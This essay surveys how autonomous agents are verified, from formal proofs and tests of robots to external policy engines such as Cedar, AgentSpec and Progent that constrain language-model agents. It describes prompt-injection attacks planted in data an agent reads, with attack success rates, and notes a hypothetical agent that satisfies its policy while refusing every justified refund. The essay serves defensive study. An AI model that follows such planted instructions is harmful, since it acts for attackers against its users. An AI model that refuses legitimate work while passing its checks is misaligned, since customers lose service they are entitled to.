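Winikoff proposes connecting testing and proof through intermediate checks, each of which changes only one thing:

- Compare selected tests of the program with a systematic run of every case within a small range. If the systematic run finds more errors, the tests are inadequate.
- Run the program and the abstract model on every case within such a range. If they fail differently, the model or the program is wrong, or the model leaves out too much.
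- Compare the model's results within the small range with the proof. Any error reveals a mistake in the proof or an assumption that it doesn't state.

Winikoff tried this on the waste-disposal robot. A hundred random tests found two of the four kinds of error possible with at least one bin, and a thousand found all four. A systematic run of 35.84 million starting situations took just under 44 minutes and found no others. The abstract model showed the same underlying problems, but it rejected negative estimates that the program had accepted. When Winikoff excluded wrong initial estimates and grids without bins, the model had no errors.

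This is good evidence that the model and the program agree in small cases. But the tests, the systematic runs and the proof all assume that the gripper never slips, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Winikoff also does not settle how much confidence the combination justifies.

Webster, Western and colleagues add real-world trials in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). They studied a robot that hands objects to a person, using formal methods, a simulator that ran the robot's real code, and experiments with the robot itself. These techniques work at different levels of detail and are meant to corroborate one another. When two techniques give conflicting results, developers have to find out which one is wrong, as in the unmanned-aircraft study, where the model turned more sharply than the simulated aircraft. Trials with a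 real robot can reveal problems that the model and the simulator leave out.

Results about different parts of a system can also be combined by logic. For a convoy of vehicles, Dennis and her colleagues used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to join unless it believes that the leader has agreed. They used UPPAAL to prove that if the vehicle receives this agreement, the vehicle ahead of the joining position has made room. Dennis concludes that a vehicle never starts to join until there is room. This conclusion also assumes that a vehicle which believes it has received the agreement has in fact received it. A forged or misread message could make that assumption false without affecting either proof.

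### What a regulator would ask

Fisher and colleagues argue that regulators need to specify the behaviour of software that replaces a pilot in much more detail than they specify a pilot's, and they divide that behaviour into three layers:

| Layer | Example in an aircraft | What a regulator could ask | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | Can it make the fine adjustments needed to land? | Simulation, analysis of the control system |
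| Rules | Rules of the air | Does it apply the rules correctly in each situation? | Model checking, proof, test scenarios |
| Principles | Airmanship | When may it break a rule, and which harm is worse? | Verification of explicit priorities, test scenarios |

A rule may forbid an unmanned aircraft to enter a certain area, but an aircraft that is about to crash should enter that area, if the area is uninhabited, rather than come down on a town. The inspection robot's emergency stop belongs to the rules layer. Benjumea and colleagues note that stopping in a hazardous location may be unsafe, but deciding when to keep moving would require principles, which the agent does not have.

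Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licences that people need for the same work. A written exam is a reasonable test of a pilot's knowledge, but software could store the answers without being able to apply them. Regulators would also have to test abilities they take for granted in people. A pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but software might detect only that the aircraft had become unstable.

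A safety requirement also needs a minimum level of service. An automated air traffic controller could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, so the regulator should specify how much traffic the controller must handle.

I think the principles layer is the least developed part of this framework. Fisher and colleagues suggest scenarios for assessing ethical decisions, but know of no proposals for testing this layer as a whole. They also say that nobody can yet turn existing written standards into specifications that verification tools can check. Regulators can therefore use the framework to see which evidence they need, but often can't use it to decide how much is enough.

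### Program errors and computer-related deaths

Some critics object that program errors are only a small part of the problem. Winikoff cites sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of roughly 1,100 accidental deaths caused by computer failures up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers accounted for over 90%, and physical faults such as electromagnetic interference for another 4%. Software bugs caused no more than 3%, or 30 deaths. Two of these involved a radiation therapy machine, and 28 occurred when a Patriot missile system failed to intercept an attack in the 1991 Gulf War. Winikoff concludes that checking programs against their specifications would not have prevented the other 97% of deaths.

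The figure is old, and Winikoff found no more recent analysis when he wrote in 2010. It also depends heavily on individual accidents. Without the Patriot failure, bugs would account for about 0.2% of the deaths. If a software fault had also caused an airliner crash that killed 300 people, bugs would account for about 24%. A low percentage may partly reflect the care that developers took with safety-critical software.

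A more important reply is that autonomy shifts decisions from people to software. An investigator may record a pilot's misjudgement of an approaching aircraft as human error, but the same mistake by an agent may come from its plans, its specification or its sensors. Verifying the plans could prevent some of these accidents, but a plan can also correctly follow a bad specification. The shift therefore makes verification more important, but it does not show that coding errors will become the main cause of deaths.

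Formal methods can also deal with some human factors. Winikoff describes work by John Rushby and colleagues, who modelled both a cockpit system and what pilots believed about it. They then used a model checker to search for situations where a pilot could think the system was in one mode when it was in another. Winikoff uses MacKenzie's figures to argue for this kind of wider verification, not for abandoning formal methods.

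Autonomous systems also create new opportunities for human error. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed and hands control to a person who hasn't been driving, that person may have only seconds to understand the situation. A proof about the agent doesn't show that the person can take over safely, so developers have to test the handover with real users.

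## Declarative rules around language-model agents

Suppose an online shop lets a language model handle complaints. The model reads a customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a refund. This agent has no written plans to verify. Its choices come from the trained weights of a neural network, which nobody can read as rules.

People can still write rules in three places around the model. A policy determines which tool calls may go ahead. A tool is any software the model can ask to run, such as a program that pays refunds. A workflow fixes the order of the steps and when the work is finished. A BDI program can make the decisions itself and call the model only for parts of the work, such as sorting complaints.

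### A rule in the prompt and a rule in a program

The easiest way to give the model a norm is to write "never refund $500 or more" in its prompt, the text it receives with each task. The model will usually comply, but no other program blocks a violation or responds to one, so the norm is neither regimented nor enforced. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) concludes that instructions in a prompt are insufficient without external checks. Text from other sources can lead a model to disregard its instructions. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so it may lose an early instruction during a long task.

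*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents depart from their users' instructions on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks. Some of the data the agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker. An agent based on GPT-4o, with no added defence, carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of cases. With the later model Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 6.8%. Better training clearly helps, but the shop still can't predict which refund its agent will handle against instructions.

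When the policy sits outside the model, the model can only propose a call, and a separate program decides whether to execute it. That program applies the same rules even if the proposal resulted from persuasive text.

### How a policy decides on one call

Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. A service that places Cedar rules between agents and their tools has been generally available since March 2026, as AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). These two rules simplify an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

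```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
    when { refundAmount < 500 };
forbid (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
    when { orderDate + 90 days < now };
```

`principal` is whoever makes the request, and `resource` is what the request concerns. Neither rule restricts them. Suppose a customer wants $120 back for an order placed 100 days ago:

1. The model proposes the call `ProcessRefund`, with the amount and the order date as arguments.
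2. A gateway intercepts the call and passes it to the policy engine.
3. The `permit` rule matches, because 120 is less than 500.
4. The `forbid` rule also matches, because more than 90 days have passed.
5. A matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, so the engine refuses the call and the refund program never runs.

If the order were 60 days old, only the `permit` rule would match and the refund would go ahead. A $700 refund for the same order would match neither rule, and AWS documents that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. Unlike the maze robot's plans, these rules give the same result in any order. The gateway also omits tools that the policy would always deny from the list it gives the model.

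The engine takes the current time from the system, but the refund amount and the order date come from the model's call. If the model gets the date wrong, the engine may permit a refund for an order that is far too old. The policy has then worked correctly on a false input, as a verified robot might when its sensor is faulty. AWS's post distinguishes arguments supplied by the model from facts like a customer's membership tier, which can come from a login token that the model can't alter. The shop could also have the refund program look up the order date itself.

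### Rules that intervene and rules for one task

Cedar permits or denies. The language in Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), *AgentSpec*, can also change what the agent does next. This rule is for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

When the robot is about to pour something, AgentSpec checks whether the target is an object that may get wet. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule stops the robot from pouring water onto a laptop but lets it water a houseplant. With other rules, AgentSpec can consult the user, make the model reconsider, or start a preset action. A rule's trigger can be an intended action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of the task. AgentSpec can therefore express some obligations, such as slowing a car when another vehicle is close ahead.

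The condition `is_into_wettable_object` is the name of a Python function that contains a list of permitted objects. Someone reviewing the rule has to read that list too, because it determines what the robot may water.

Progent is narrower in what it can do but adapts its policy to each task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read messages and post the summary. Once it has learned the recipient's Slack name, it needs permission to post only to that person:

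```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == alice }, fallback: return message
```

A language model writes the first policy and proposes each update. This creates a risk, because one of the messages might contain an attacker's request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might add permission to send email. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula about numbers, text and other data can be true. Let Φ(v) mean that the old policy allows a tool call with arguments v, and Φ′(v) that the new one does. The update is a narrowing if this holds for every tool:

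```
for all v:   Φ′(v) → Φ(v)
```

Progent automatically applies updates that narrow the set of allowed calls. It treats every other update as an expansion, which needs approval. This guarantees that the set can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

Their overview defines an expansion more loosely, as an update that allows a strictly larger set of calls. Under this definition, an update that removed permission to post on Slack but added permission to email a stranger would count as a narrowing, because neither set of allowed calls contains the other. The formula correctly classifies this update as an expansion, so the guarantee depends on the software following the formula rather than this definition.

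### Deciding when the work is finished

Workflow rules can also check whether a result is good enough. Many language-model agents repeat a loop in which the model thinks, acts and reads the result until it decides it is finished. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) object that nothing outside this loop can reject its output. They propose separate verifiers for the overall request, the division into subtasks and each step, with a controller that enforces the verdicts. If an agent uses up its attempts at one level, it must decline and name the level that failed.

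Some verifiers are ordinary programs, such as one that checks whether the answer appears in the text the agent retrieved. Others are language models that judge questions no simple program can answer. Afoud and Wu built part of the design and tested it with a small model of eight billion parameters on questions that require four successive searches. Without verification, the agent answered none of ten and ran until it reached a limit. With verification but no planning stage, it answered eight and declined the other two. The ordinary programs made eight of the nine corrections.

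The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions. The design also limits repeated actions and the amount of text in the loop, so Afoud and Wu can't separate the effects of those limits from those of verification. They claim no formal guarantee, since each check covers one result of one run. An answer can also appear in the retrieved text and still be wrong. The pilot does suggest that a few written checks can make a weak agent stop for a stated reason.

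### What a solver can prove about a policy

Cedar has no loops or stored state, so software can translate its rules into formulas and examine all possible requests at once. To prove that the shop's policy never permits a refund of $500 or more, a developer could write a reference policy that permits every refund below $500 and no others. The software would then check whether the shop's policy permits nothing that the reference policy forbids.

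The same tools detect faults similar to those in SLEEC rules, such as a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. They also detect a rule that permits everything, and a `permit` rule that a broader `forbid` rule always overrides.

These results assume that the policy engine follows Cedar's semantics. Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a matching `forbid` rule always leads to a denial. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust. The developers run both versions on huge numbers of random policies and requests and investigate any difference, a method called differential testing. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing another 21. The random tests can't prove that the Rust code is correct, but they found faults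 that code review and unit tests had missed, which supports combining the methods.

A policy engine is only one part of the system that executes a call. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* extends the proof to more of that system. It asks where each of the languages and toolkits it compares records who may act, on whose authority and with what evidence. In toolkits, these facts are often scattered across prompts, settings and logs. The paper's own language, Touba, links them in one declaration for each agent. A small formal model allows a tool call only if this condition holds:

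```
G = (g₁ ∧ … ∧ g₈) ∧ (¬NeedHuman ∨ approved) ∧ active ∧ (n < L)
```

The eight checks g₁ to g₈ test, for example, whether the agent has declared the tool, whether its caller may use it and whether the arguments have the right types. The call must also have any human approval it needs, the run must still be active, and the number of calls so far, n, must be below the limit L.

The proof goes through every kind of step in the model and shows that none can execute a call without G. It covers any response a language model might give, because a response can propose a call but can't change the checks. The paper also reports an automatic search of 203,712 states. As in mutation testing, ten versions were deliberately weakened, and the search detected the fault in each. The proof assumes that the checks are correct and that no action bypasses them. Touba's compiler and runtime have been tested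 but not proved correct.

This kind of proof does not depend on the model, so it still holds when a supplier replaces the model with a new version, whereas benchmark results for the whole agent have to be collected again.

### Benchmarks for the whole agent

A benchmark runs the model, its rules and simulated tools together. These are the main results for AgentSpec with handwritten rules and for Progent with model-written ones:

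| Measure | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec: hazardous household tasks carried out | 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% |
| AgentSpec: safe household tasks completed | 58.62% | 54.26% |
| Progent: successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent: successful attacks on ASB, another benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The second row matters as much as the first, because a robot that never moved would also avoid every hazard. With AgentSpec, the robot failed to complete about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. Shi and colleagues report that agents using Progent completed as many legitimate tasks as before, or slightly fewer.

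Wang and colleagues also report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs written by a coding agent. In response to 750 risky requests, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% of 364 programs if one excludes two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they considered them harmless. In tests of a self-driving car, AgentSpec prevented all eight kinds of traffic violation, but the rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios, so this is weak evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

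The checks themselves took less than three milliseconds on average, while the agents needed about 10 to 25 seconds per task. Asking a person or having the model reconsider takes longer.

Progent's main results show how well its model-written policies worked when its formal guarantee offered no protection. Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion of the policy automatically, to imitate a careless user. Under this setting, the attack success rate on AgentDojo dropped to 1.0%. With the first policy fixed for the whole task, the rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

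A defence that stops every attack in a benchmark may still fail in use, just as an aircraft that has flown without a failure may still have one. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing the defence, so a fixed set of attacks isn't a fair sample of later ones.

In *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, any reduction in completed tasks was also hard to detect. Seven models each tried seven business cases five times with each of five methods, three of which used common toolkits. Touba's standard version completed all 35 runs with six models and 30 with the seventh. A more structured version completed between 21 and 35. No method completed more runs than the standard version with any model, but the differences between methods were within the range of chance.

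### When a model writes the policy

AWS lets administrators describe a policy in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. AWS documents two checks on the result, a comparison with the list of available tools and an analysis using automated reasoning. These checks would reject a rule about a tool that doesn't exist, but not a limit of $5,000 where the administrator meant $500, because both limits are logically valid.

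Wang and colleagues tested rules written by OpenAI's model o1. The rules stopped 87% of unsafe programs and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% both as the share of risky cases stopped and as the precision, which normally means the share of stopped cases that were risky. It also gives a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases stopped, so the lower figure is the more cautious estimate of that share.

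The faults are easier to interpret than the percentages. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants. Another rule failed to prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. The model's rule against collisions made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres. Someone who knows the task could spot these faults by reading both the rules and the functions behind them.

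Reading a policy is a less reliable check when the policy changes. AWS claims in its post that auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar, but an example in the same post shows how they might misread a change. One rule permits bulk discounts "unless" the order includes limited-edition products. A developer adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but it allows discounts that it used to block, such as one on 73 limited-edition items. Cedar's analysis reports that the new version is "more permissive", and the reviewer can decide whether it should be.

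People also tire of approving requests. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider. Careful review is more realistic with so few requests than when a user must approve every tool call, although Shi and colleagues accept that a user may still approve the wrong expansion.

### Does a proven policy make the agent trustworthy?

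AWS describes a policy as a safety envelope within which the agent can operate freely. This suggests that the agent can't do harm, however badly the model behaves, if it affects the world only through its tools, the policy forbids every harmful call, and the engine enforces the policy.

The first premise is not quite true, because a customer may act on an agent's false advice without the agent calling any tool. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text from Progent's scope, and a policy covers only the tools whose calls pass through it.

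The second premise is much weaker, because it is often impossible to tell from a call's arguments whether the call is harmful. A refund for a broken lamp and a refund for a lamp that arrived intact can have the same amount and date. Progent's rule in the Slack example restricts who receives the message but not what it contains. Actions that are each permitted can also be harmful in combination. For example, many small refunds can cost the shop more than the single large one that the policy forbids, and the solver can't detect this if the rules apply to only one call at a time.

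An agent can also comply with a policy without doing its job. An agent that refuses every justified refund violates neither of the shop's two rules. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* distinguishes an agent's mandate, which describes its task, from its executable contracts, which restrict what it may do. Passing the checks establishes only that the agent complied with the contracts.

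*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them. The solver's check on updates doesn't remove this problem, because a policy that starts too broad can stay too broad without ever expanding.

The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that the shop's agent can't pay a refund of $500 or more through that gateway if the proof, the engine and the gateway are sound. This limits the damage from any single mistake, even if the shop knows nothing about the model. The shop needs other evidence that the agent treats customers fairly.

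### Rules that take account of history

One reply to the problem of accumulated harm is to let rules refer to earlier actions. AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that does this, in 2026. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a rule for an agent that sells shares. In outline, it reads:

```
permit SellShares
when temporal { formerly within 1h: ApproveSale,
                same stock, same number of shares, approved }
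```

The agent may sell only if someone approved a sale of the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Other rules can count actions or add up amounts, so the shop could limit total refunds as well as individual ones. AWS also shows a rule that permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up in the past hour. The lookup is a proxy, because it doesn't show that the customer wanted to pay that account.

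These rules need careful wording. The share rule checks whether a matching approval exists but not whether an earlier sale has already relied on it, so a developer who wants a separate approval for every sale has to add that requirement. The formal model in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* includes it by tying each approval to one particular call. Rules about totals also have to specify whether actions in progress count, since an agent may start several at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), a single word can determine whether they count.

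The history covers only one session, and a time window can't exceed 24 hours. A limit on refunds per session therefore doesn't limit a customer's refunds over a month. The engine also needs a complete and reliable record of events.

The greatest drawback is the loss of proof. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A developer can therefore use the analysis to prove that no single refund reaches $500, but not to prove that a rule limiting the total works as intended. Developers can run such a policy in a mode that only records its decisions, which gives them test evidence before the policy takes effect.

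The other reply is to narrow the permissions themselves. An agent that only answers questions about deliveries doesn't need the refund tool. This keeps the policy simple enough to analyse, but the agent can do less. Shi and colleagues' agent, for example, couldn't have completed Alice's tasks with its first policy. Any agent that it calls needs narrow permissions too. In Touba, an agent that may call a specialist gains indirect access to whatever services the specialist offers.

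### A BDI program that calls the model

Developers can avoid some of these problems by returning the main decisions to a written program. Dignum and Dignum's proposal is to start from a traditional agent and let a language model fill in particular parts. For the shop, such a program could look like this in AgentSpeak:

```
+!refund(R) : recent(R) & amount(R, A) & A < 500
    <- ask_model(R, Reason); !settle(R, Reason).
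+!settle(R, damaged) <- pay(R).
+!settle(R, unclear) <- ask_person(R).
```

The order's age and the refund amount come from the shop's database. The model reads the complaint and returns either `damaged` or `unclear`. If it returns anything else, no plan applies and the shop doesn't pay.

A model checker can verify this program too, by treating the language model's answer like a sensor reading and trying each possible value. It could establish that, whatever the language model answers, the agent pays only if it believes the order is recent and the amount is below $500. It could also establish that the agent always asks a person to decide an unclear case. A policy that only permits or denies calls can't guarantee that the agent will ask, because it can't make the agent take the next step.

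The shop would still have to measure how often the model correctly recognises a damaged lamp in real complaints, because the check wouldn't show this. The operators of an inspection rover would likewise have to measure how often its camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Classification is easier to test than an agent's whole behaviour, because each complaint has one answer and a person can say whether it is right.

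The approach also requires programmers to foresee situations again. AWS objects that a hard-coded workflow defeats the purpose of putting a language model in charge. The objection is fair for open-ended tasks such as Alice's list, where nobody knows in advance which tools the agent will need. It is weaker for refunds, because the shop already has rules about them and a wrong payment costs money.

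A developer can give the model more freedom by letting it propose whole plans, which the program checks before adopting. There are too many possible plans for a model checker to try each one, so the proof must be about the check that every plan has to pass. That check is in effect another policy, with the same difficulty in judging purposes. However, a BDI program can compare a proposed plan with the goal it is meant to achieve and test after each step whether the expected result has occurred.
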